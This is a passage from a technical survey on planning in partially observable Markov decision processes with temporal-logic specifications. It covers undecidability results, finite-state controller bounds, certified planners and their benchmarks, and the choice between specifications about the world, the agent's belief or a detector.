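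To find out whether the agent can be safe with probability one, the program marks every support that contains an unsafe state. It then deletes every action that could lead to a marked support, marks any support that has no actions left, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. If the starting support is unmarked at the end, the agent can stay safe by always choosing one of the remaining actions. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger show that if the starting support is marked, no policy is safe with probability one, however much memory it has.

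The test can ignore the sizes of the probabilities because any collision happens after a finite number of steps. If some sequence of possible moves and readings leads to a collision, the probability of that sequence is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. The collision probability is therefore zero only when no possible sequence ends in a collision.

Reachability with probability one also depends only on the support, but it permits failures that have probability zero. If a door sticks on 90 per cent of attempts, a robot that keeps trying will open it with probability one, even though an endless series of failures is possible. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) combines the two requirements, so a policy must reach its goal with probability one and enter a bad state with probability zero. Carr and colleagues use belief supports in a similar way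 to build shields for learned policies.

In the crossing example, looking never changes the support {clear, occupied}. Crossing could lead to a collision, so the program deletes that action, and only a robot that never crosses is safe with probability one. The result would be the same if the false "clear" rate were one in a billion instead of 0.1.

Suppose instead that the sensor never reads "clear" when the crossing is occupied, but still reads "occupied" one time in ten when it is clear. One "clear" reading then shrinks the support to {clear}, from which crossing is safe. A robot that takes at most three readings and crosses at the first "clear" gets across with probability 0.799 and never collides. With the original sensor, the two-reading rule got the robot across with probability 0.648 and carried a small risk of collision.

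The program often doesn't have to build the whole graph. If a policy keeps the agent safe starting from one support, it also keeps it safe starting from any subset of that support, so the program can store only the safe sets that aren't contained in larger safe ones. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) introduced a method of this kind for games against an opponent, and the method also works for safety in POMDPs.

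### States that share no winning action

An agent may be unable to guarantee success even when it could succeed from every state it might be in if it knew which one it was in. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the agent has to visit state s₂ or s₃ infinitely often. An agent that sees its state can do this by alternating between s₀ and s₃, taking action c in s₀ and action a in s₃. But s₀ and s₃ produce the same observation. The agent must take c in s₀, and taking c in s₃ leads to a sink, a state it can never leave. So no policy succeeds with probability one from the support {s₀, s₃}, the set of states the agent might be in.

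The same model has another pair of states, s₂ and s₅. The agent succeeds from either one by repeating action a, so it can be sure of success without learning which of the two it is in. A planner that values each state as though the agent could see it treats both pairs as certain successes, so it rates actions a and c equally in the initial state, although only c is optimal.

The mistake also affects probabilities. Suppose an agent's belief gives probability 0.5 to states from which only action a wins, 0.3 to a state from which only c wins, and 0.2 to a losing state. If the agent must commit to an action now, it can guarantee a success probability of only 0.5, by choosing a. Adding up the probabilities of the winning states gives 0.8, which is too high because no single action wins from all of them. Zhou and colleagues build lower bounds like the 0.5 into their planner.

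### Why the threshold question is undecidable

The proof uses an agent that receives the same observation in every state. It learns nothing from these observations, so a deterministic policy is a list of actions fixed in advance. Such a POMDP is equivalent to a probabilistic finite automaton, a finite-memory machine that reads a word letter by letter, chooses each next state at random, and accepts the word with some probability. The letters correspond to actions, so deciding whether some policy reaches the target with probability above one half is the same problem as deciding whether the automaton accepts some word with probability above one half.

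Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that no algorithm can decide emptiness for every probabilistic finite automaton. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, Rote (2024) traces the history and notes that most later papers wrongly credit Azaria Paz, whose 1971 book reproduced their proof. Rote also presents a different proof, published by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton in 1989, which is easier to outline.

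Condon and Lipton's proof starts from a two-counter machine, a computer with a finite program and two counters that can grow without limit. Such a machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and no algorithm can decide whether a given one will halt. For any such machine, they construct a probabilistic automaton that reads a word and tests whether the word correctly records a halting run of the machine.

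Most of the test is easy, but the automaton also has to check that each counter value follows from the one before. The values can be arbitrarily large, so it can't store them and instead compares the lengths of two blocks of letters by tossing coins. It tosses a red coin twice for each letter in the first block, an orange coin twice for each letter in the second, and a blue and a green coin once each for every letter in both blocks. If the blocks are equally long, it tosses all four coins the same number of times. If they differ, it tosses either the red or the orange coin less often than the others, so that coin is more likely than the others to come up heads every time.

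An unbroken run of heads for red or orange, but not for blue or green, is therefore evidence that the lengths differ, and the reverse is evidence that they match. The automaton also tracks the difference modulo 12, which catches small differences. When the lengths differ, the evidence favours "different" by at least 2,048 to 1.

Clear evidence is extremely rare, so the word has to repeat the record many times. For a run of m steps, Rote estimates about 5 × 4^(m²) repetitions, or 8 × 10⁶⁰ for a run of ten steps. With enough repetitions, the automaton accepts a correct record with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, no correct record exists, and the automaton accepts every word with probability at most 0.01. An algorithm for the threshold question could distinguish these cases and so decide whether the machine halts, which is impossible.

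Approximating the best probability doesn't help, since an estimate accurate to within 0.4 would be enough to separate 0.99 from 0.01. Rote shows that the question is undecidable even for automata with two letters whose transition probabilities are all 0, ½ or 1. It is also undecidable for one fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 letters when only the starting distribution varies.

### What finite memory changes

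Some tasks need a policy whose memory grows forever. Suppose a robot meets a new crossing every day, survives its collisions, and must cross infinitely often but collide only finitely often. It can take as many readings as it likes each day before crossing. If it always waits until "clear" readings lead by two, it has the same small chance of a collision every day, so with probability one it will collide infinitely often. If it instead waits for a lead of n on day n, the expected total number of collisions is only about 0.023, and it meets the requirement with probability one.

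No finite-state controller can do this, because it can't count without limit. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a POMDP of the same kind. Its belief-support graph has no winning policy either, since the supports cannot record how confident the agent has become.

The undecidability proofs for probability one and positive probability rely on policies like this. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol therefore studied policies that are finite-state controllers, as any real controller must be. They prove that if some finite-state controller meets an LTL-type requirement with probability one, then so does one with at most 2^(3d|S|) nodes, where |S| is the number of states and d is the number of priority levels used to encode the requirement. The same bound holds for positive probability, and it makes both questions EXPTIME-complete.

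The proof of the bound starts with a successful controller of any size and merges memory nodes that lead to the same kinds of long-run behaviour. At each merged node, the new controller chooses at random among all the actions that the original nodes used. If the original controller succeeds with probability one, so does the new one, and the same holds for success with positive probability. The exact probability of success can change, however, so the argument gives no bound for a threshold such as 0.99.

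Remembering only the belief support may not be enough, even when a small controller exists. In an example by Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, six states look alike, and the agent must eventually stop visiting two of them. After any action all six states are possible again, so the support never changes. The agent keeps returning to the two bad states forever if it always takes a, always takes b, or chooses between them at random. If it alternates a and b, it eventually enters a loop that avoids the bad states, and a controller needs only two nodes to do this.

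The threshold question is still undecidable when policies are restricted to finite-state controllers. In Condon and Lipton's proof, the successful policy is a finite list of actions, and a finite-state controller can carry it out. The length of the list depends on how long the machine runs before it halts. No computable formula bounds that running time for every halting machine, so none can bound the number of nodes a controller might need.

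Fixing the number of controller nodes in advance makes the question decidable. It is NP-complete for controllers that don't randomise, according to *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025). *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) explains that the problem for randomised controllers is equivalent to choosing the unknown probabilities in a Markov chain.

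The crossing robot that randomises instead of counting is a simple case. If it crosses with probability x after each "clear" reading, its collision probability is 0.2x/(9 + x), and its success probability is 7.2x/(1 + 9x). Both rise with x, so the best choice under a collision limit of 0.005 is x = 3/13. Adding nodes adds unknowns and raises the degree of the polynomials, but a computer can still decide whether a solution exists.

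### What undecidability means in practice

Undecidability rules out a single algorithm that works for every POMDP. A designer can still solve a particular POMDP, or certify a controller that a person, a planner or a neural network has found. The designer can also search through larger and larger controllers. For reachability, if some policy exceeds the threshold, this search will eventually find one. If none exists, the search goes on forever, and there is no general rule for when to stop. Failing to find a ten-node controller that exceeds the threshold therefore doesn't show that the task is impossible, or that the best controller found so far is close to the optimum.

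A deadline makes the question decidable in principle, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to check. With three actions, two possible observations and five decisions, there are 3³¹, about 600 trillion, though planners have much better methods than trying them all. Checking a finite number of steps can also settle some questions about endless runs. If no policy can avoid a collision for 100 steps with probability at least 0.99, then no policy can avoid one forever with that probability.

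Discounted rewards have a similar advantage. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 200 adds less than 0.001 to the total, so planning for 200 steps closely approximates the best value. For the long-run average of undiscounted rewards, however, Chatterjee and Chmelík prove that no algorithm can decide whether some policy keeps the average above a given level with probability one, even when policies are limited to finite memory.

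Even when a guarantee is decidable, meeting it can require a very large controller. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger describe an agent in one of several loops whose lengths are different prime numbers. It doesn't know which loop it is in, so it must time its actions to be safe in all of them. With loops of lengths 2, 3, 5 and 7, the model has 19 states, but a controller that is safe with probability one needs at least 210 nodes. At each step, the agent has an even chance of leaving its loop and starting again, so the probability that it reaches the 210th step of any given attempt is about one in 10⁶³. A designer who requires safety with probability one must provide for this event, even though it will never matter in practice.

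Many models are easier than the worst case. In *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) point out that policies with little memory are often enough to reach a target with probability one. They encode the search for such a policy as a large logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, which looks for values that make the formula true. This avoids building the exponentially large belief-support graph.

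Another approach is to identify kinds of POMDP for which the hard questions become decidable. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP strongly revealing if, whenever the agent moves to a new state, there is some chance that it receives a signal identifying that state for certain. Uncertainty then can't build up forever. For these models, the belief-support graph correctly determines whether any given LTL formula can be satisfied with probability one. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) partly extends this result to thresholds by proving that an algorithm can approximate the best satisfaction probability to any desired accuracy in exponential time.

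Belly and colleagues also use this idea to test POMDPs that aren't revealing. They add a small chance of an identifying signal at every step, which can only help the agent. If no policy succeeds with probability one with these signals, none does in the original model. They suggest first running a faster test that assumes the agent always sees its state. That test misses some impossible tasks, such as one where the agent must immediately choose between two actions, each right in a different state. The test with occasional signals detects that this task is impossible, because sometimes no signal arrives before the agent has to choose.

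At the crossing, an identifying signal might be an occasional camera image that shows the whole road. A robot that waits for such an image could cross whenever the road is clear and never collide, provided the image is never wrong. If the image can be wrong even once in a billion times, "occupied" stays in the belief support, and the robot can no longer cross with a collision probability of exactly zero.

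## Planning methods that return a certified policy

No algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP and formula, so planners look for a good policy in a known model and report a number with it. Depending on the method, this number is the exact probability that the policy satisfies the formula, a lower bound on that probability, an estimate of it from simulation, or a value the policy may not achieve. A designer who wants a certificate needs to know which of these the planner reports.

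### Searching over controllers of a fixed size

*Formal Methods for Control Synthesis in Partially Observed Environments* (Sharan, 2014) limits the search to finite-state controllers with a chosen number of memory nodes. The method translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which never has a choice of moves. The automaton has one or more pairs of sets, each made up of an "avoid" set and a "repeat" set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the repeat set infinitely often and the avoid set only finitely often. This condition can express ◇□depot without a jump.

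As with a Büchi automaton, fixing the controller gives a finite Markov chain, and a program can calculate the exact probability that the chain satisfies the formula. A recurrent class now counts as good if, for some pair, it contains a repeat state and no avoid state.

Finding a better controller is harder, because a tiny change to the controller can change the satisfaction probability from one to zero. In an example of Sharan's, the agent is in a repeat state, where action a keeps it there and action b sends it to an avoid state. From the avoid state, either action brings it back. The satisfaction probability is one if the controller never chooses b, but if it chooses b with a probability of even one in a million, the agent returns to the avoid state infinitely often and the satisfaction probability is zero.

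Sharan's search adjusts the controller's probabilities in small steps, following the slope of the satisfaction probability. It can't cross a gap like this one, because its formulas keep the probability of every permitted move above zero. The search therefore needs the number of nodes and the permitted moves to be fixed in advance. Sharan gives a randomised procedure that looks for a starting structure with at least one good recurrent class. From there the search proceeds to a local optimum, a controller that no small change improves.

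*Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick, 2020) gives an algorithm that adds nodes to a finite-state controller when it can no longer improve the existing ones. The user can stop it at any time and keep the current controller. The paper divides the nodes into two groups, and the controller can move from the first group to the second only once. After that move, the probability of visiting an avoid state must be zero. The algorithm maximises a discounted count of visits to repeat states rather than the probability of satisfying the formula, so the designer still has to compute that probability from the finished controller's Markov chain.

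In both cases the final evaluation is a certificate for that controller and a lower bound on what the best policy could achieve.

### Finite tasks with a limit on failure

Designers often want an agent to do well on some measure, such as fuel use, while keeping the probability of breaking a rule low. In *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023) maximise a reward while requiring the agent to satisfy a formula with at least a chosen probability. They write the formula in finite-trace LTL, which has the same operators as LTL but is evaluated when a run stops, so "eventually" means before the end and "always" means until the end.

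A deterministic automaton can read a finite run and finish in an accepting state exactly when the run satisfies the formula. If the agent receives a reward of 1 when the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, its expected reward under any policy equals its probability of satisfying the formula.

The planner then adds a bonus for satisfying the formula to the ordinary reward. In each round, an off-the-shelf POMDP solver finds a policy for the current bonus, and simulation estimates how often that policy satisfies the formula. The planner raises the bonus if the estimate is below the threshold and lowers it if the estimate is above. After K rounds there are K policies, and before each run the agent picks one at random and follows it to the end.

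Mixing policies like this can keep the overall risk within the limit while leaving a high risk on some runs. Suppose the crossing robot takes two readings on five attempts out of six and one reading on the rest. Its overall collision probability is exactly the permitted 0.005, and it gets across in 66 per cent of attempts instead of 64.8. But on the attempts with one reading, the collision probability is 0.02, four times the limit. In one experiment by Kalagarla and colleagues, an agent could collect reward in either of two corners, one of which hid an object it had to avoid. It usually went past the corner where its sensor worked better, located the object, and then settled in the safe corner. On rare runs it ignored the object and collected the larger reward.

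The satisfaction probability in that experiment was 0.81, although the threshold was 0.85. The method allows such misses. Its theorem guarantees the threshold only up to a shortfall of

(R_max − R* + ε) ÷ B + 2G√(2 ln 3 ÷ K),

where R_max is the best reward an agent could get by ignoring the formula, R* is the best reward it could get while meeting the threshold, ε covers errors in solving and simulation, and B is the highest price allowed. G is 1 when the formula is the only constraint. With K = 100, as in one set of experiments, the second term alone is about 0.3, so a threshold of 0.9 guarantees no more than 0.6. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 88,000 rounds.

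The policies did much better than this in simulation. For a threshold of 0.9, their estimated satisfaction probability was 0.89 with B = 5 and 0.92 with B = 500, at a small loss of reward. The designer therefore has a statistical test of the policy but only a weak certificate.

Finite runs also make some requirements easier to satisfy. The experiments use a default discount factor of 0.99, which is equivalent to stopping each run with probability 0.01 at every step, or after 99 steps on average. An agent with a collision risk of 0.001 per step would satisfy "always avoid a collision" with probability 0.91 over such a run, but with probability zero over an endless one.

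The approach first appeared in *Optimal control of partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022), and the later version allows an inexact solver. In *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) drop probabilities and look for a controller that satisfies a finite-trace formula whatever values the hidden inputs take.

### Point-based planning and its overestimate

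POMDP solvers that maximise reward can handle thousands of states. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) turns the whole LTL problem into a reward problem and uses one such solver, SARSOP.

A point-based solver builds a collection of plans and records how well each one does from each hidden state. Suppose the crossing robot should cross if the road is clear and give up if it is occupied. The plan "cross now" is right with probability 1 if the road is clear and 0 if it is occupied. "Look once and trust the reading" is right with probability 0.9 in both cases. With a belief of 0.8 that the road is clear, the plans score 0.8 and 0.9. The higher score is a lower bound on the best policy's score, because one of the plans achieves it. The solver improves its plans only at selected beliefs, mostly ones that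 good policies are likely to reach. SARSOP also calculates an upper bound and stops when the two bounds are close enough.

Bouton and colleagues turn a formula into a reward by finding success states in the product, from which an agent that could see the state would satisfy the formula with probability one. Reaching one gives a reward of 1 and ends the problem. In their largest test, a rover with 12,545 possible states had to collect a good rock and leave without ever picking up a bad one. The solver took 87 seconds to show that the best achievable probability of success was between 0.979 and 0.980. A drone problem with only 2,402 states was harder because the drone had to keep track of a ground agent that could be in many places outside its view. After three and a half hours, the solver ran out of memory with its bounds on the probability of success still 0.019 apart.

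These bounds are sound when reaching a success state is enough to satisfy the formula, as it is for "eventually reach the exit". For □◇depot, only the upper bound is valid. It holds because any run that satisfies the formula reaches a success state with probability one. The lower bound can fail because it only covers the probability of reaching a success state, and an agent that can't see the state may have no way to keep returning to the depot afterwards.

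The experiments of Bouton and colleagues don't expose the problem, because each task ends when the agent reaches its goal, can be solved without seeing the state (for example, by never picking up a rock), or is impossible even for an agent that sees the full state.

### Rewarding only what one policy can guarantee

Zhou and colleagues designed their planner to avoid this overestimate. They call a set of product states a winning support if a single policy, based only on the belief support, satisfies the formula with probability one from every state in the set.

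To find winning supports, the program first finds the regions of the product in which a fully informed agent would succeed. It discards every belief support that has no state in any of these regions, which makes the graph of supports much smaller. Among the remaining supports, it looks for groups in which the agent always has an action that keeps it in the group. It then pairs each support in a group with each state in that support. If the agent can reach an accepting state from every pair, then choosing at random among the actions that keep it in the group will lead it to visit accepting states infinitely often with probability one, so every support in the group is winning.

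The reward for a belief b depends on which winning supports it contains:

- If the whole support of b is winning, the reward is 1.
- If only smaller sets within it are winning, the reward is the largest probability that b gives to any one of them.
- If it contains no winning support, the reward is 0.

This reward is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. Suppose an agent with belief b switches to the policy for a winning support Θ, acting as though it knew the true state was in Θ. The true state is in Θ with probability b(Θ), and in that case the policy satisfies the formula with probability one. The policy may also succeed when the true state is outside Θ, so the satisfaction probability is at least b(Θ). The average of b(Θ) over all the beliefs at which the agent might switch is a lower bound for the whole run.

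Switching as soon as possible is often a mistake. In one example, the belief gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to three states, and only the second state is a winning support. Switching immediately guarantees a winning probability of only 0.1. If the agent first takes a certain action, the probability of the second state rises to 0.73.

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide when to switch. Starting from the agent's current history, it runs 30,000 simulations, increasingly trying the actions that have worked best so far. Each simulation draws a possible state from a large sample and uses the model to simulate actions and observations. Each node of the search tree stores the exact belief support for its history, and each winning support inside it appears as an extra action, "switch to this policy". When a simulation takes that action, it scores 1 if the sampled state is in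 the winning support and 0 otherwise, so the average score estimates b(Θ). The agent then takes the action with the best average, receives a real observation and searches again.

### What the experiments measure

Zhou and colleagues first compare the planner with older methods on a toy problem. The agent must visit s₃ or s₈ infinitely often and never enter s₂ or s₇. The only winning support is {s₈}. Their planner takes the agent through a series of known states, including s₃. The final move leads to s₈ with probability 0.8 and to s₇ with probability 0.2. The planner then switches to the policy for {s₈}. The guaranteed probability of satisfying the formula is 0.8, which is exact for this policy because entering s₇ violates the formula.

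The method of Bouton and colleagues calculates a probability of 1, but the actual probability under its policy is 0. Its solver treats s₃ as a success state and stops planning there, so the policy gives no useful actions after that state. The agent knows when it is in s₃, but the method overestimates the probability because it assumes the agent will still know its state later.

Zhou and colleagues also test a deterministic controller with one memory node, which achieves 0 as well. This comparison is weak because the successful route is a fixed list of five actions followed by two alternating ones, so a controller with seven nodes could follow it and would also achieve 0.8.

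They then run the planner on larger problems from the planning literature. This is a selection of their results:

| Task | Product states | Time to find winning supports (s) | Planning time (s) | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hallway: reach C and stay there | 180 | 0.02 | 53 | 0.707 |
| Rocks, 4 × 4: sample a good rock, then exit, never touching a bad one | 1,024 | 42 | 79 | 0.453 |
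| Rocks, 5 × 5: reach a good rock and stay there | 1,200 | 0.1 | 120 | 0.455 |
| Rocks, 7 × 7: same task | 2,352 | 0.2 | 160 | 0.003 |
| Grid, 50 × 50: reach goal 1, avoid traps | 7,500 | 11 | 82 | 0.334 |
| Grid, 50 × 50: visit goal 1 infinitely often, avoid traps | 5,000 | 2 | 68 | 0.530 |
| Grid, 120 × 120: reach goal 1, avoid traps | 43,200 | 191 | 183 | 0.000 |
| Grid, 120 × 120: visit goal 1 infinitely often, avoid traps | 28,800 | 66 | 184 | 0.058 |

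The planner can process more than 40,000 product states on a single processor thread in a few minutes, but some of the success probabilities are close to zero. These low values are probably due to the limits of the search rather than the difficulty of the tasks. The rock task has no deadline, so a slightly larger grid should not reduce the chance of success from 0.455 to 0.003. On the largest grid, the search looks only 250 steps ahead. Crossing that grid from one corner to the opposite corner takes 238 successful moves, or about 300 attempts when one in five fails, so a distant goal may be out of range.

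On the 50 × 50 grid, the planner reports 0.334 for reaching goal 1 and 0.530 for visiting it infinitely often, even though any run that visits the goal infinitely often also reaches it, so reaching it can't be the harder task. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the automaton for reaching the goal, which has three states while the other has two. The extra state makes the product larger, so the planner needs more simulations. A designer who only wants the agent to reach the goal would therefore do better here to specify infinitely many visits.

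Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the probabilities in their table, but the figures are probably averages from the search. In the log for the toy problem, the search value starts at 0.766 and rises to 0.797 by the time the agent switches, although the guaranteed value is 0.8 throughout. Even the final belief is an estimate, with 792 of 1,000 sampled states in s₈. Search averages tend to be too low because they include exploratory moves that the agent would not make, but no particular average is guaranteed to be below the true value.

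A designer could still obtain a certificate from this method. When the agent is about to switch, a program can calculate the agent's belief exactly with Bayes' rule, and b(Θ) is then a proven lower bound for the rest of the run. A bound that holds before the run starts would take more work, because the agent searches again at every step with random samples, so there is no fixed policy to check in advance. The designer would have to save the planner's choices as a policy and sum b(Θ) over every observation sequence, weighted by the sequence's probability.

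### What is lost when the automaton has to guess

Zhou and colleagues treat the best satisfaction probability in the POMDP as equal to the best probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often in the product. This is correct for an MDP but appears to be wrong when the state is hidden, because they use a limit-deterministic automaton and the agent has to choose when and where the automaton jumps.

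An algorithm can decide whether some policy achieves □◇depot with probability one, but no algorithm can decide this for ◇□depot. The product therefore can't always turn the second kind of task into the first without loss, because that would make the second decidable.

For example, a heater that is off has an even chance of switching on at each step, and once on it stays on. The agent can't observe it. The formula "eventually, the heater is always on" holds with probability one whatever the agent does. In the product, however, the agent succeeds only if it jumps when the heater is already on. If it jumps after n steps, it succeeds with probability 1 − ½ⁿ, which approaches one as n grows but never reaches it.

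This is the only kind of loss for a single "eventually always" requirement. If a policy satisfies ◇□p with probability v, the probability that p holds at every step from n onward approaches v as n grows. An agent that jumps late enough can therefore satisfy the requirement with probability arbitrarily close to v.

The loss can be much larger when the agent has to choose between jumps. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines whether a is true forever or b is true forever, and the agent never learns the result. The formula ◇□a ∨ ◇□b, where ∨ means "or", is certain to hold. If the automaton has one jump for "a forever" and another for "b forever", the agent has to guess, and it succeeds in the product with probability one half. The algorithm of Zhou and colleagues can't avoid the guess because it applies the same jump to every state in the belief. An automaton with a single jump, followed by a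 check for "a forever or b forever", would avoid the loss, so the size of the loss depends on how the program translates the formula.

The lower bound still holds, because every run that the automaton accepts satisfies the formula. A bad guess can only make the product's probability too low. The planner may then be optimizing for less than the best achievable probability, and a low result may come from the automaton rather than the task. In the published benchmarks, only tasks of the form "reach this place and stay there" need a jump, so they can incur only the vanishing loss of the heater example.

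The other methods use deterministic automata, so their products give the exact satisfaction probability of every policy. However, a deterministic Rabin automaton can require the agent to visit some states only finitely often. This is a drawback for a planner that relies on winning supports, because it brings the undecidable kind of requirement back into the product.

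## Whether a specification speaks of the world, the belief or the detector

A planner that uses a labelled model treats "collision" as true exactly when the robot has hit something. A robot on a real road lacks these labels, and designers often write the specification about its belief or its sensor output instead. "Always avoid a collision" can then mean that no collision occurs, that the robot always believes a collision is unlikely, or that its detector never reports one.

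The robot that crosses the road after two "clear" readings can satisfy the second and third of these requirements and still collide. Suppose it has no contact sensor, so it can't tell afterwards whether it hit anything. Its software logs a collision only when the robot drives onto the road after an "occupied" reading.

| What the formula is about | Formula | Satisfaction probability, independent errors | Satisfaction probability in fog, where the second look repeats the first error |
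|---|---|---|---|
| The world | □¬collided | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| The belief | □(b(collided) ≤ 0.005) | 1 | 1 |
| The detector | □¬logged | 1 | 1 |

The robot crosses only when it gives "occupied" a probability of 0.003, and after crossing it gives the same probability to having collided. It never drives after an "occupied" reading, so the log stays empty. But the robot collides in two attempts out of 1,000, or 20 out of 1,000 in the fog, and its belief and its log are the same either way.

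A robot can also satisfy a requirement about the world while violating one about its belief. For example, a robot that crosses a clear road without looking avoids a collision, but violates the belief requirement because it assigns a collision a probability of 0.2.

### Formulas about the belief

*Distribution Temporal Logic* (Jones, Schwager and Belta, 2013) defines a logic with two kinds of basic statement. A state predicate is true when the hidden state belongs to a given set. A belief predicate is true when some function of the belief is below zero. The usual temporal operators, apart from "always", can combine the two kinds, so one formula can describe both what happens and how sure the agent is.

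One paper's introductory example has three coins that land heads with probability 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An agent flips one of them repeatedly without knowing which it is. A temporal-logic formula requires the agent to name the most likely coin once the entropy of its belief falls below a threshold. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 1.58 bits when the three coins are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. If the threshold is 0.8 bits, the agent can name a coin after four tails in a row, which bring the entropy down to 0.72. It names the first coin, which is correct with probability 0.83.

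Jones and colleagues gave a method for monitoring runs, not for finding policies. After a run, a program checks the belief predicates at each step, lists the sequences of hidden states that fit the recorded actions and observations, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that satisfy the formula. They applied it to a simulated rescue robot in a building with two rooms. If the robot was sure enough that a room held a survivor and was unsafe, it had to carry the survivor to the other room. It also had to continue until little uncertainty remained about either room.

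Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications*, added "always" to the logic and enforced formulas while the robots were running. Their method uses a barrier function h, which is negative for forbidden beliefs and zero or positive for permitted ones. For an "always" requirement, the method limits how quickly any action may reduce h. If h can lose at most half its value at each step, for instance, it may approach zero but never becomes negative. For an "eventually" requirement, h starts below zero and must rise. With the settings in their experiment, h must close at least 1 per cent of its remaining distance to 0.1 at every step. Starting from −0.5, it therefore becomes positive within 179 steps, provided that a suitable action always exists.

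In one simulation, a drone searched for a sample, a small tracked robot located obstacles, and a Segway without external sensors had to fetch the sample. The formula required the believed probability that the Segway was in the same place as the tracked robot or an obstacle to stay at or below 0.1, and the believed probability that it had reached the sample to eventually exceed 0.5. The Segway's own policy repeated one command and broke the first requirement many times. With a filter that replaced unsuitable actions, the Segway met both requirements. However, the published algorithm predicts the next belief from a single observation for each action, while a guarantee would have to cover every observation that could follow.

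Xuan and Wang (2025), in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives*, plan for such formulas in advance. The formulas' propositions are linear inequalities on the belief, such as "the probability of state 12 is above 0.9". Xuan and Wang consider only co-safe formulas, which a finite part of a run can satisfy. Their method combines the formula's automaton with the belief and uses Monte Carlo tree search to maximise the probability of reaching an accepting state. Point-based solvers don't work here because they score a plan by averaging over hidden states, and such an average can't express whether a belief has passed 0.9.

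Their test has a drone and a randomly moving target on a 4 × 4 grid. The drone's sensor reports only the rough direction of a target that is beneath it or next to it. The drone must locate the target, meaning that its belief gives one state more than 0.9, and only then enter a landing zone:

◇located ∧ ◇landed ∧ (¬landed until located)

In 100 simulated runs the drone succeeded 87 times, taking 40.71 steps on average. Four of the failures exceeded the 100-step limit, and Xuan and Wang attribute the other nine to randomness in the search. They prove that the search converges to the best policy if it looks far enough ahead, but in the experiment it looked only 20 steps ahead, about half the length of a typical successful run. The proof therefore does not guarantee the 87 per cent success rate.

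Formulas like this one are useful when the agent should look before it acts. A formula about hidden states can require the drone to be above the target, but the drone may get there by luck while its belief remains uncertain. Similarly, if a designer accepts a collision probability of 0.25 at the crossing, the best robot under that limit never looks, because the crossing is occupied only 20 per cent of the time. Requiring the robot to stay off the road until b(clear) is at least 0.95 forces it to take at least one reading.

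Belief formulas are also easier to monitor, because the agent always knows its own belief and therefore which state the automaton is in. With a formula about the world, the automaton's state may be hidden from the agent.

### From the belief back to the world

If the model is correct and the agent updates its belief exactly, the probability of being in a state at a given time equals the average belief in that state over all possible histories. The crossing robot crosses in 65 per cent of attempts, and its belief in a collision is then 0.0031, so the collision probability is 0.65 × 0.0031, or about 0.002. A limit on the belief therefore limits the real probability at that moment.

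For the crossing, the limit covers the whole run because "collided" is a permanent state. If the robot can hit something and carry on, the limit applies to each step separately and the risk builds up over the run. The limit in the Segway experiment also applies to each step, so it gives little information about the probability of completing a whole mission without a collision.

If the model is wrong, even the limit for a single step can fail. Suppose the crossing robot's sensor errs 30 per cent of the time, but the model puts its error rate at 10 per cent. After two "clear" readings the robot still computes a collision risk of 0.3 per cent, but 4.4 per cent of its crossings end in a collision. The belief formula holds on all of those runs. Planning can make this worse. A planner that must reach a given level of confidence will tend to choose the sensor whose accuracy the model overstates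 most, because that sensor appears to reach that level fastest.

### When a classifier supplies the labels

A labelling function maps each state, or each move between states, to the set of propositions that are true there. In a simulator, it may be a line of code that compares two positions. On a real robot, it is often a neural network that classifies camera images, in which case a formula about "red light" refers to the network's output rather than the light itself.

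*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reward machines. A reward machine is an automaton that reads the labels and gives a reward when it changes state, so it can reward a sequence of events as well as a single one. In the paper's mining task, the robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot. The machine moves from "no gold" to "gold" at the first successful dig and gives a reward of 1 on delivery. The robot always knows the machine's state if the labels are correct, but if they aren't, that state is hidden and the task becomes a POMDP of the same kind as the product of a POMDP and an automaton.

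In the mining grid, four cells contain gold and two contain worthless pyrite. The robot can't tell the two apart, and for each cell it has only a fixed estimate of the probability of gold. Li and colleagues compare three ways of using these estimates.

The simplest method is to threshold each detection at 0.5. One pyrite cell has an estimated 0.6 probability of gold, so its label is "gold" every time, and the machine moves to "gold" as if this were certain. Digging again doesn't expose the error, because repeated digs in the same cell give the same evidence and the probability stays at 0.6. Ten independent detections of this strength would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.98. In the experiments, the robot often dug at this cell and went straight to the depot with pyrite.

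The second method keeps a probability for each machine state but treats every detection as a new, independent chance of success. For a cell with an estimated 0.3 probability of gold, it computes the probability of having gold as 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten, although the contents of the cell have not changed. Robots trained with this method dug repeatedly in the same place.

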